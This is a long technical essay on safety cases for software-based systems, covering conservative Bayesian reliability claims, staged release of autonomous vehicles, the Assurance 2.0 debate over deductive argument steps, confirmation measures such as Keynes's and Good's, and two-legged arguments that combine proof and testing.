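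Such assumptions can be less cautious than they look. An assessor might keep p at 0.9 and treat every q between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the system is faulty, so that a faulty system would fail half its demands on average. After 1,000 successes, this assumption puts the chance of reaching 10,000 at 99.99%, because the tests have ruled out nearly all the values of q that made it look cautious. The worst-case figure is 92.9%, and the difference comes from the assumed spread of q. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) has since derived worst-case predictions from collections of such problems.

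### Releasing a system in small steps

Prior confidence in the safety of self-driving cars reduces the testing they need, but not to a practical amount. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) find that an assessor who began 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target would still need 69 million fatality-free miles to be 95% sure that they met it. They suggest starting with a smaller claim, such as a 95% chance that the self-driving system will cause no accident over the next few months. Safe operation during those months then becomes evidence for a longer period or a larger fleet. Developers of AI models also release some systems in stages, but Bishop and colleagues support each stage with a calculation.

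The "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation that meets the required confidence. With p = 0.92 and a requirement of 95%, the horizon is about five times the operation completed so far. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can therefore run for about another ten months within the horizon.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. After t months, the horizon h satisfies

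(t + h)² = 6t²

which makes h about 1.45t. A year of safe operation then supports about another year and a half, instead of five years. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years before production starts at ten a month. The horizon immediately drops from 120 months to about 10. If production starts at three a month and rises to ten a year later, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months after production begins.

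These steps don't change the chance that the design contains a fault. If p is 0.92, the chance of an accident from such a fault over the fleet's whole life is at most 8%, whatever the schedule. With a slow release, fewer vehicles are likely to be on the road when the fault causes its first accident, and the operator can then stop the others. The benefit depends on a prompt response to that accident, and the response to the first 737 MAX crash was not prompt.

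Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have substantial confidence that a car that must cope with any public road is free of faults. They substitute 80% confidence that its accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, which is close enough to zero for a short trial. If the developer requires a 90% chance of no accident, the next stage can include up to three times as much driving as has already been done. For example, one car could run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for another. Treating the 10⁻⁸ rate as zero works for about the first 100 vehicle-months at 10,000 kilometres a month, because over that distance it adds only about a 1% chance of an accident. The method can therefore justify a pilot, but not a fleet of millions.

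### How doubt limits a claim

An assessor may prefer to state a belief about the pfd itself, such as 99% confidence that it is at most 10⁻⁴. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, gave a general formula for the worst case, which for the shutdown system's top claim was a one in twenty chance of failure at 95% confidence. If the assessor is 1 − x confident that the pfd is at most y, the expected pfd can be as high as

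(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

With x = 0.01 and y = 10⁻⁴, this is 0.010099, or about one failure in a hundred demands. The 1% doubt makes the usable figure about a hundred times worse than the claim. Tightening the claim to 10⁻⁹ at the same 99% confidence would hardly help, because the result can never be smaller than x.

When the Sizewell B reactor was being licensed in the early 1990s, its computer-based protection system originally had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure with enough confidence. A review of the wider safety case found that 10⁻³ would be sufficient, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection and could support a stronger reliability claim. Regulators accepted the lower figure on evidence such as the quality of production and extensive static analysis, and later statistical tests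 supported it with high confidence.

Bishop and colleagues recall that people at one stage seemed to reason that, because they were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, they could treat 10⁻³ as true. By the formula, this requires 99.91% confidence in 10⁻⁴. The assessment did not make clear how confident anyone was.

Operation without failure soon lowers the bound, because it is evidence against the very high failure probabilities behind the worst case. If an assessor starts 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005, the expected pfd could be as high as 0.0105. After only 50 demands without failure, the bound falls to 0.00057. More successes bring it closer to 0.0005, but it can fall below that only if the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults. With any such probability, however small, enough successes can push the bound as low as desired.

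A second argument can also limit how high the mishap probability could be if the main claim is false. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of a mishap is 10⁻⁷ per mission, but it is 10⁻² if that claim is wrong. The average is about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the 10% chance that the claim is wrong. Strigini suggests looking in the safety analysis for "backup claims", such as facts that would support 10⁻⁴ even if the main argument failed. Such a claim would lower the average to about 10⁻⁵. Engineers often leave these facts unused because they add nothing if everyone treats the main claim as certain.

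### Where the prior comes from

Conservative inference makes worst-case assumptions only about what the assessor leaves unstated. It accepts the assessor's value for p, the prior probability that the failure rate is zero, and can't detect when that value is too high. If the assessor states 0.9 but the evidence supports only 0.5, the worst-case chance of reaching ten times the test length without failure is 60%, not 93%.

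One source for p is the record of earlier projects. If an assessor starts out ignorant of how often a development method succeeds, and then sees it succeed in n out of n projects, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance of success in the next project as (n + 1)/(n + 2). If success means a fault-free product, eight out of eight would justify p = 0.9, and p = 0.99 would take 98 out of 98. The rule assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, but nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It also assumes that the earlier products were fault-free, which years without failure can't prove. To avoid this second problem, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest claiming only that the earlier products had failure probabilities close to zero. The calculation still works if the remaining probability of failure is small enough over the period in question.

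Formal proof is another possible source of evidence that software is fault-free, but it relies on descriptions of the system and its environment, and either may be wrong. "Fault-free" must mean free of any fault that could cause a dangerous failure in actual use, including faults in the requirements. MCAS met its requirements, so a high probability that the software matched its specification would have been little evidence that the 737 MAX was safe.

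High prior confidence has been badly wrong before, even after expensive development and verification. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that the evidence needed to set p is not widely available, though companies with good internal records may have it. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed an experiment to test whether software standards justify confidence in fault-freeness and whether predictions based on that confidence are correct.

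A single failure reduces p to zero, however many successes came before it. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as a strength. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally withdraw it, find the cause and repair it. The repaired product counts as a new one and needs a new prior. Engineers may instead show that the failure had another cause, or that the fault is rare enough to accept. Either way, they can no longer rely on the original argument.

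### Whether the tests match real use

Test results support a failure rate only for the conditions that the tests represent. Engineers must select simulated demands with the same frequencies as real ones and notice every wrong response. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the faulty sensor, so more runs would not have revealed how pilots coped with the alerts that the sensor set off.

Belief in fault-freeness carries over to a new setting more easily than a failure rate does. If the range of possible demands and the correct responses stay the same, a fault-free system remains fault-free even when rare demands become common. But q may change greatly, because it depends on how often the demands that expose a fault occur. New demands outside that range can undermine both the belief in fault-freeness and the estimate of q.

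The tests may also be less independent than the formula requires. A thousand simulated reactor faults that differ only slightly may amount to a few tests repeated many times. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor allows for this possibility, a longer run of successes can eventually lower the worst-case confidence in a limit on the pfd. One explanation is that an unbroken run also fits the hypothesis that the tests keep repeating one another. The problem does not arise if the assessor gives some probability to the system having no faults. In the paper's reactor example, where the assessor starts out 70% confident that the system has no faults, further successes never reduce confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

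When a car's software is updated or the car moves to a new operating area, assessors must decide how much the old evidence still counts. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of the conservative method that use safe driving before an update as evidence about the updated car, if there are grounds to believe the update was an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a move between operating areas. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in the old area and 9% in the new one, which supports a prior judgment that the car will do no worse there. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, worst-case confidence is 84% without the old evidence and about 90% with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area. Further driving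 in the old area adds little, because the prior judgments limit how much it can raise confidence.

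## Whether each step of the argument must be deductive

Even good test results support only part of a safety case. An argument has to connect them and the other evidence to the top claim, and safety engineers disagree about whether every step of that argument must be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive, so that its claim must be true if the statements below it are. Engineers in the tradition that grew up around GSN also accept inductive steps, in which those statements only make the claim likely.

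### Natural language deductivism

Bloomfield and Rushby call their position "natural language deductivism". The claims are in ordinary English, but readers treat the whole argument as a proof of the top claim from the evidence and the stated assumptions. The premises are only plausible, unlike the axioms of a mathematical proof, so the conclusion is only plausible too. If the subclaims strongly suggest a claim without guaranteeing it, Bloomfield and Rushby infer that the step is fallacious or that a subclaim is missing. In their 2020 manifesto, they asked for steps "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Their wording was stricter by 2024, when they held that anything less than a deductive argument must have gaps or errors that could hide a safety flaw.

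In Assurance 2.0, an argument is judged by its validity and its soundness. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whatever the statements mean. Every step has the same simple form (these statements together imply that one), so software can check validity from the diagram. All the parts must connect, the diagram must have a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or a declared assumption. But a valid argument can still be absurd, such as "The breakers are red, and if the breakers are red the system is safe, so the system is safe."

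A sound argument is valid and has true premises. The premises include the reasoning steps, so people must read the written justification for each step and agree that its subclaims imply the claim. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) describe soundness as a yes/no measurement. An argument with one failed step in 200 is unsound, not 99.5% sound.

To make steps easier to check, Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds:

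| Kind of step | What it does | Example for the shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The system is reliable enough" becomes "its pfd is below 10⁻⁴" |
| Calculation | Works out one value from others | Adding up the limits for the hazards |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim over a list of parts, hazards or periods | "All hazards are controlled" becomes one subclaim per hazard |
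| Substitution | Carries a claim from one description of the system to another | "The source program cannot halt" supports "the installed program cannot halt" |
| Evidence incorporation | Turns a result into a claim about what someone measured | The analysis report supports "the tool found no way for the program to halt" |

Reviewers have a standard question for each kind of step. For the substitution in the table, they would ask whether the compiler could have introduced a fault. Bloomfield and Rushby want specialists to develop and review long technical answers separately from the argument, as "theories" that many safety cases can cite.

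An example from Michael Holloway of NASA illustrates the benefit. A teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. Tim meets all the legal requirements, has never had an accident, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. These facts would satisfy many parents, but they don't imply that Tim is a safe driver, because he might have passed his test last week. Under Assurance 2.0, the father would look for an established account, based on accident statistics, of what makes young drivers safe, and would then only have to check that it applied to Tim.

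### The side-claim about hazards

In the shutdown case, the step from the claim that the identified hazards are controlled to the top claim is deductive only because of the side-claim that there are no other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the engineers must have considered the hazards "both individually and in combination".

The addition in the shutdown case allows the listed hazards to occur together, but it omits any unlisted hazard created by a combination of events that are harmless separately. For example, the rods might have to start falling within two seconds, while the software occasionally takes 1.5 seconds to send its signal and the breakers occasionally take one second to open. Neither delay is one of the listed hazards (a wrong decision, a halt or a stuck breaker), and the system can tolerate either by itself. If both occur on the same demand, the rods start to fall half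 a second late. This is a fourth way to miss a demand, and a team that examined the software and the breakers separately could easily overlook it.

If W is the side-claim, S₁ to S₃ are the subclaims and C is the claim, the step states that if W holds, the subclaims imply C:

W → ((S₁ and S₂ and S₃) → C)

This is logically equivalent to

(W and S₁ and S₂ and S₃) → C

The side-claim therefore has the same logical role as any other subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby draw it separately because the subclaims describe the system, while the side-claim ensures that the list of subclaims is complete. If W is false, C may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

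### The case against inductive steps

Rushby objects to inductive steps partly because safety cases are too large for anyone to take in at once, so reviewers need to be able to check one step at a time. Anyone who calls a step inductive admits that it has a gap. Rushby argues that if the gap is insignificant, they could have called the step deductive, and if something elsewhere in the case fills the gap, nobody can judge the step by itself.

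He also argues that an inductive step conceals an unknown premise. Write the step as

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

There should be some further statement a that would close the gap:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

If nobody can imagine such a statement, the original step was a fallacy. If the author knows anything about a, leaving it out is irresponsible. If the author knows nothing about a, nobody can tell how much doubt it represents.

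This argument doesn't account for gaps whose size is known. Passing 50,000 simulated demands doesn't prove that the shutdown software meets its limit on wrong decisions, but it gives 92% confidence that it does, so the assessor knows roughly how strong the inference is. Rushby would reply that this is a step from evidence to a claim, where he allows judgments of degree. His rule allows uncertain inference only in these steps, at the bottom of the argument.

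An author can also make any step deductive in form alone by adding the side-claim "if these subclaims are true, so is the claim", which closes the gap without adding information. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the placeholder "something missing here" for unfinished steps, because its lack of evidence reminds everyone of the gap. They accept inductive steps while a case is under development. In a finished case, a side-claim is useful only if it is about the system or its environment and evidence could support or refute it.

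### Indefeasible support

Assessors can't directly see whether the premises of a safety case are true. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for indefeasible support, an idea from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. According to Rushby, philosophers from Plato until the early 20th century generally accepted that knowledge was justified true belief. Bertrand Russell then described someone who looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly concludes that it is two, although the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her justified belief is true only by luck. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published other cases of this kind, and philosophers have been trying to repair the definition ever since.

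Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson in 1969, and Peter Klein in 1971, proposed that knowledge also requires that there be no defeaters, which are roughly facts that would destroy the believer's justification if the believer learned them. The woman with the stopped clock fails this condition, because learning that the clock had stopped would remove her reason for the belief.

Lehrer and Paxson pointed out that some apparent defeaters are misleading. In their example, you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was far away and that his identical twin was in the library. Hearing this would make you less confident, but she is a compulsive liar and the twin doesn't exist. They concluded that you still know Tom took the book. Reviewers of safety cases also have to separate real defeaters from misleading ones.

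A safety case can reach a true conclusion by luck, as a person can read the right time from a stopped clock. Suppose the program that judges the shutdown tests has a fault and reports a pass every time. The shutdown software may be reliable enough, and 50,000 passes appear to prove it, but unreliable software would have produced the same result.

Rushby wants a standard for when a belief is justified well enough to act on, not a definition of knowledge. He requires assessors to have searched so thoroughly that they can't imagine any new evidence that would change their belief, whereas the philosophers' condition depends on all the facts, including those that nobody has discovered. An indefeasible safety case in Rushby's sense can therefore have a false top claim if everyone involved failed to imagine the same thing.

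Indefeasibility also sets a stopping point for work on a case. Developers and assessors can stop once they have identified the doubts and are confident that none would change the decision, even if some doubts remain. For example, it doesn't matter whether the breakers stick on one demand in 30,000 or one in 40,000, since both rates are within the limit. The rule is less clear about how hard to search for doubts. Rushby accepts that people may search more or less rigorously depending on the risk, but he sees no way to measure this and recommends searching "as rigorously as feasible". The effort behind a case can therefore vary by degree even though the standard gives a yes-or-no verdict.

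### Arguments with degrees of support

The best-known alternative to the deductive model comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his model, a claim rests on data, and a "warrant" justifies the step from the data to the claim. "Backing" supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the support for the claim is, and a rebuttal lists exceptions. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens or he has become a naturalised American. For the shutdown system, the argument would be that the three hazards are within their limits, so presumably the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, unless there is another hazard. A deductivist would turn the "unless" into a side-claim and remove the "presumably".

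Toulmin influenced some pioneers of safety cases, which Rushby regards as unfortunate. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. Assurance 2.0 keeps it only in part, because reviewers still need to know about reactors or aircraft to judge whether a side-claim makes a step deductive.

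In *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues prefer valid and sound arguments but accept inductive steps, because they think a provably sound argument is unobtainable for most systems with the evidence typically available. They give each claim a level of "assurance", a qualitative statement of how confident one can be that it is true. The level depends on confidence in the subclaims and on how strongly they bear on the claim.

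They also use the philosopher Trudy Govier's distinction between linked and convergent support. Support is linked if the argument needs all the subclaims, as it needs the limits for all three shutdown hazards, and convergent if each subclaim supports the whole claim separately, as when tests and a mathematical proof both indicate that the software makes the right decisions. In a deductive step, a second convergent subclaim is redundant because the first is already enough to imply the claim. Rushby lets assessors weigh several items of evidence together at the bottom of the argument, but above that level a second line of support adds nothing to the proof. It may still matter a great deal for safety, as Strigini's "backup claims" do when the main claim is wrong.

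Govier opposed deductivism as a general theory of argument. She held that many good everyday arguments are not deductive, and that critics distort them by adding premises to make them so. For example, it is reasonable to argue that Tim will probably get his friend to the game safely because he has driven for two years without an accident. The deductive version needs a premise such as "anyone who has driven for two years without an accident will drive safely today", which is false. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their approach doesn't describe informal argument in general. They adopted the originally pejorative label "natural language deductivism" "with pride" for the special case of assurance arguments. That seems fair, since safety engineers who notice a missing premise can collect evidence for it, while a critic of someone else's conversation can only guess what the speaker meant.

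Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, keep inductive steps but divide the case into two arguments. The safety argument covers only hazards and how the design controls them. The confidence argument, which can be made without numbers, gives reasons why a sceptical reader should believe the safety argument. Markers on the GSN diagram show where the confidence argument applies, which can be a link between a claim and its subclaims, the argument and its context (such as the list of hazards), or a claim and its evidence. For the shutdown tests, it would give reasons to trust the results, identify what the testers still don't know, and show why these "assurance deficits" are too small to cause concern.

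Hawkins and colleagues wanted to stop authors from filling safety arguments with material "just in case". Rushby cites their complaint but rejects their solution, the confidence argument. He thinks people need one only because inductive steps have no clear criterion of adequacy. He would instead use each step's written justification to give the reasons for believing that step.

The two approaches can produce very similar documents. One diagram by Hawkins and colleagues includes the assumption "All hazards are completely and correctly identified", which Bloomfield and Rushby could use as a side-claim. But reviewers of a confidence argument must decide whether the remaining gaps are tolerable, while reviewers of a deductive step must decide whether the subclaims and side-claim imply the claim. Hawkins (2025) has since argued in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that improving the process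 of writing safety cases will help more than new notations or tools.

### Whether formality catches real mistakes

Patrick Graydon, who helped develop that approach, later looked for evidence that formal arguments are better. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, he points out that "formal" can mean using fixed rules for drawing diagrams, symbols instead of words, or deduction instead of induction. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed making arguments more formal in at least one of these senses, and none had substantial evidence of a benefit. He credits only Rushby with openly treating the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing.

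Graydon also doubts that formal checks would catch the mistakes people actually make. An earlier review of three real safety arguments by Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies of seven types. In 16 cases the author gave the wrong reasons for a claim, and in 10 the language was ambiguous. None of the seven types was strictly formal, meaning an error in the pattern of reasoning that a computer could detect without understanding the words. In Graydon's example, a program receives the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. It proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river because it cannot detect that "bank" is used in two senses.

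These findings are mainly evidence against symbols and automatic checking, and Bloomfield and Rushby leave the meaning of claims to human reviewers. Eleven of the 45 instances were omissions of key evidence, hasty generalisations, or conclusions about a whole system drawn from its parts. A reviewer who asks what else must be true for the conclusion to follow has a good chance of noticing such mistakes. But an author can make a step deductive by stating a hasty generalisation as a rule, which is then a false premise. Graydon suggests experiments with volunteers, such as comparing how well they understand formal and informal versions of the same argument. A similar experiment could test whether reviewers find more mistakes when steps have to be deductive.

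### Whether the doubt has only moved

Graydon's most direct objection concerns hazards. In most safety arguments, he says, the premises are that the team identified hazards adequately and that all identified hazards are acceptably managed, and the conclusion is that all hazards are acceptably managed. An accident caused by an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion. Changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified" would make the step deductive, but Graydon believes that this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

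Rushby agrees that, strictly speaking, every safety case is inductive, because nobody is omniscient. But he insists that the side-claim about hazards is "not a trick", because it focuses doubts on the evidence for the list of hazards, such as the method the team used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past.

Making a step deductive moves the doubt into a side-claim but doesn't reduce it. Suppose an assessor is certain of the three hazard limits in the shutdown case and 95% sure that there are no other hazards. If the step is inductive, the limits give the top claim at least 95% support. If it is deductive, the top claim also depends on the side-claim that there are no other hazards, which is only 95% likely, so the support is the same. But the side-claim gives people something specific to investigate, unlike a statement that the step is "95% reliable". A second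 team could repeat the hazard review without seeing the first team's list, and any new hazard would prove the side-claim false.

The side-claim about hazards is also hard to support. Graydon gives the example of a householder who looks into her garage, sees no car and concludes that there is none. He says we should believe her to the extent that her search was adequate. A garage is easy to search because it has walls, but the possible hazards of a complex system have no such boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that diligent use of a well-accepted method of hazard analysis might be enough evidence for the side-claim. But a team can apply a good method diligently and still miss a hazard, so the inductive step that Graydon described remains, between the evidence and the side-claim.

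Once assessors accept the evidence for the side-claim, the argument no longer shows the remaining doubt, whereas an inductive step would at least leave the gap visible. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore examine doubts and probabilities separately, rather than relying on soundness alone.

Even a clearly stated side-claim offers no protection unless someone tests it under realistic conditions. Boeing did not do this for its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

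## How much a piece of evidence counts

Even a fully deductive safety case rests on evidence, which supports claims to varying degrees. Logic can show that one claim follows from others, but a test record isn't a claim, so assessors have to judge how strongly it supports one. Bloomfield and Rushby call evidence a bridge from the world of observation to the world of logic, and they assess its strength with probabilities.

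### Measured and useful claims

Assurance 2.0 adds evidence to the argument in two steps. The first leads to a measured claim, which only describes the evidence, such as "the tests reached the required coverage". The second leads to a useful claim about what the evidence means for safety, such as "there is no unreachable code". Unreachable code is code that should never run in service, such as a debugging routine that the developers disabled but left in. It is hazardous because a fault may make it reachable, with unpredictable results.

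The measured claim is usually easy to establish, so most of the doubt lies in the step from it to the useful claim. If testers derive their tests from the requirements, and those tests exercise the whole program, the program should contain no code that the requirements don't call for. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest a side-claim that the testers measured coverage on the executable code, not the source program. A compiler can add instructions that aren't in the source, so if the testers looked only at the source, the measured claim could be true and the useful claim false. If a case went straight from the test report to "no unreachable code", reviewers would have no step at which to ask which code the testers measured.

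The same confusion arose in wartime when the US Army Air Force asked a group of statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Damaged planes returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot on the fuselage, 1.55 on the fuel system and 1.11 on the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But these figures described damage that planes had survived, and the Air Force needed to know which damage brought planes down. If enemy fire hit every part about equally often, the engines of returning planes had fewer holes because planes hit there often didn't return. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised adding armour where the returning planes had the fewest holes.

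### Weighing evidence against prior belief

The probability of a claim C given evidence E, written P(C|E), may be high only because the assessor already believed C, so a high value does not by itself show that E strongly supports C. If an assessor was 95% sure that the shutdown program could not halt, and is 96% sure after reading the static analysis report, the report has contributed very little.

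Confirmation measures isolate that contribution. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including one that the economist John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921 and one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C|E) / P(C)]

Good(C, E) = log [P(E|C) / P(E|not C)]

Keynes's measure compares belief in the claim with and without the evidence. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Both are zero for irrelevant evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Good's measure is also the amount the evidence adds to the logarithm of the claim's odds, P/(1 − P), where P is the probability that the claim is true.

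Suppose the analysis report raises the assessor's probability for the claim from a neutral 0.5 to 0.9. With logarithms to base 10, Keynes's measure is log (0.9/0.5), or 0.26. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "rather lukewarm" and suggest also asking for the judgments behind Good's measure. This is a little harsh, since even certainty would score only log 2, or 0.30, from a neutral start.

Good's measure requires the assessor to estimate how often the tool would give a clean report on a program that can halt. Suppose the estimate is 60%, compared with 95% for a program that cannot halt. The measure is then log (0.95/0.60), or 0.20, which is weak discrimination. With these figures, a clean report would raise the confidence of an assessor who started at 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. To justify 90% confidence, the tool would have to pass no more than about 11% of the programs that can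 halt. The assessor's two sets of judgments are therefore inconsistent, and at least one needs revision. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using several measures partly because doing so can expose such conflicts.

The measures can also rank the same evidence differently:

| Belief before | Belief after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
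| 95% | 96% | 0.005 | 0.10 |

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this but expect the measures to agree about the strong evidence that assurance requires. The third row suggests otherwise. Raising belief from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, yet Keynes's measure gives this little weight. Good's measure seems better suited to safety cases, where belief is often high before the last and most expensive evidence arrives.

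A claim with a high score can still be improbable. If someone draws a card and reports that it is an ace, the probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4. Good's measure is log 17, or 1.23, which is higher than any value in the table, but the claim is probably false. The example also shows a problem for deductive arguments, which is that evidence can support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. "The card is the ace of hearts" implies "the card is red", yet learning that the card is an ace leaves the probability of red at one half. To address this, Bloomfield and Rushby require strong support for each part of a compound claim. For example, a static analysis report might strongly support the first half of "the program cannot halt and its requirements are correct" and be irrelevant to the second.

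### From a weight to a pass

To judge whether an argument is sound, assessors have to turn the weight of each piece of evidence into a yes or no. The software tool for Assurance 2.0 lets them mark an evidence step as "accepted" once they judge that its weight exceeds a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a calculation but accept a written justification if it considers how far the evidence strengthens the claim or distinguishes it from the alternatives. Their later method uses measures such as Good's to check how well the evidence discriminates, and then P(C|E) to express confidence in the claim.

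There is no universal threshold for when evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the threshold should balance cost and confidence, and that people often strike this balance informally, if they state it at all. Developers propose what counts as enough, and assessors accept it or ask for more. Nešić et al. (2021) also describe a threshold in methods that calculate belief in a claim. These methods treat the claim as true once the calculated figure passes a predefined value. In aviation, DO-178C removes much of the applicant's choice by fixing the test coverage for each software level.

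Statistical testing allows a more exact threshold. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of 4,603 demands without failure, which support a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. If the system fails once, 6,635 successful demands support the same claim equally well. But according to *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007), the British nuclear industry would not accept a failure in such a test, even if the statistics still supported the claim. The industry therefore applies a binary rule in addition to the graded measure.

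### Why the second piece of evidence should be different

Once assessors have accepted some evidence E₁, the value of further evidence E₂ depends on how surprising it would be. The rules of probability give

P(C|E₁ and E₂) / P(C|E₁) = P(E₂|C and E₁) / P(E₂|E₁)

The right-hand side is large when E₂ is unlikely given E₁ alone but likely given both E₁ and the claim. After many successful tests, another success is already likely, so the right-hand side cannot be large.

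Suppose an assessor has seen the shutdown software pass its tests and is 80% sure that it never makes a wrong decision. If the software has a fault, the assessor expects a wrong decision on one demand in 20,000. Faulty software would pass another 1,000 tests 95% of the time, so passing them raises the assessor's confidence only to 81%. Suppose the engineers instead attempt a mathematical verification, which succeeds for 95% of fault-free programs and 20% of faulty ones. Success would raise confidence from 80% to 95%.

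A much longer test could achieve as much on paper, but only if the assumptions behind the testing are true. Bloomfield and Littlewood write α for the doubt that remains when the assumptions hold, and p for the probability that they don't. If the claim may be false whenever the assumptions are, the total doubt can be as high as

α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 1%, the total doubt is about 2%. More tests can reduce α, but the total doubt cannot fall below p.

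A two-legged argument is meant to overcome this limit by supporting the same claim with two lines of evidence that rest on different assumptions. A British defence standard suggested logical proof for one leg and statistical testing for the other, and the safety case for the Sizewell B protection system also had two legs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expects high confidence in the lowest-level claims about AI models to be very hard to reach, and suggests that diverse sub-arguments might help there too.

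The confidence gained from adding a second leg of evidence depends on whether the two legs' assumptions fail together. Bloomfield and Littlewood consider two statistical legs with α and p both at 10%, so that either leg alone gives 81% confidence. They cautiously assume that two valid legs give no more confidence than one, which limits the combined confidence to 90%.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
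|---|---|
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

A proof and a test can do better, because a successful proof makes the claim certain if its assumptions are true. If the proof's assumptions and the test's assumptions each have an independent 10% chance of being false, confidence rises to 98.1%, compared with 81% from the test alone and 90% from the proof alone. But if the assumptions always fail together, the test adds nothing to the proof's 90%. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that such assumptions are independent. If engineers discover that their tests misrepresented real use, they may also have misunderstood the requirements when they wrote the specification for the proof.

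Littlewood and Wright modelled one source of this dependence. Engineers verify a program against a specification, while testers judge its responses against an "oracle", the source they use to determine the correct response. Either may be wrong, and a mistake in one makes a mistake in the other more likely. In one example, the specification and the oracle each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that both are. Successful verification alone leaves 12% doubt that the pfd is below 10⁻³, failure-free testing alone leaves 7.4%, and the two together leave 6.2%. If the errors were independent, their formula would give about 3% for the two together.

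Bloomfield and Littlewood also give a more encouraging example, in which each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave only 4.5%. In this example, the specification and the oracle are both wrong with a probability of 10%, compared with 17.5% if their errors were independent. The large gain therefore comes from legs whose errors coincide less often than independent errors would. Engineers can try to design such legs, but Bloomfield and Littlewood note that similar claims about redundant systems usually meet with justified suspicion.

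### When good news lowers confidence

Evidence that seems to favour a claim can count against it. Good's example is the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens and no other ravens, while the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Each also has a million other birds. A bird chosen at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, where the claim is false. If we pick a black raven, we are therefore probably in the second world, and Good's measure is about −1.

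Littlewood and Wright found a similar effect in their model of two-legged arguments. An expert begins 80% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 failure-free tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. Adding the successful verification to the successful tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%.

This happens because the expert was almost certain beforehand that the specification was correct, but gave the program less than a 1% chance of being perfect. Verification against a correct specification would catch nearly every imperfect program, so the program would probably fail verification. Under the model's precautionary assumption, any program passes verification against a wrong specification. A pass is therefore about a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong, so it raises the expert's doubt about the specification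 from 0.04% to 3.7%. A program built to a wrong specification is more likely to have a high pfd.

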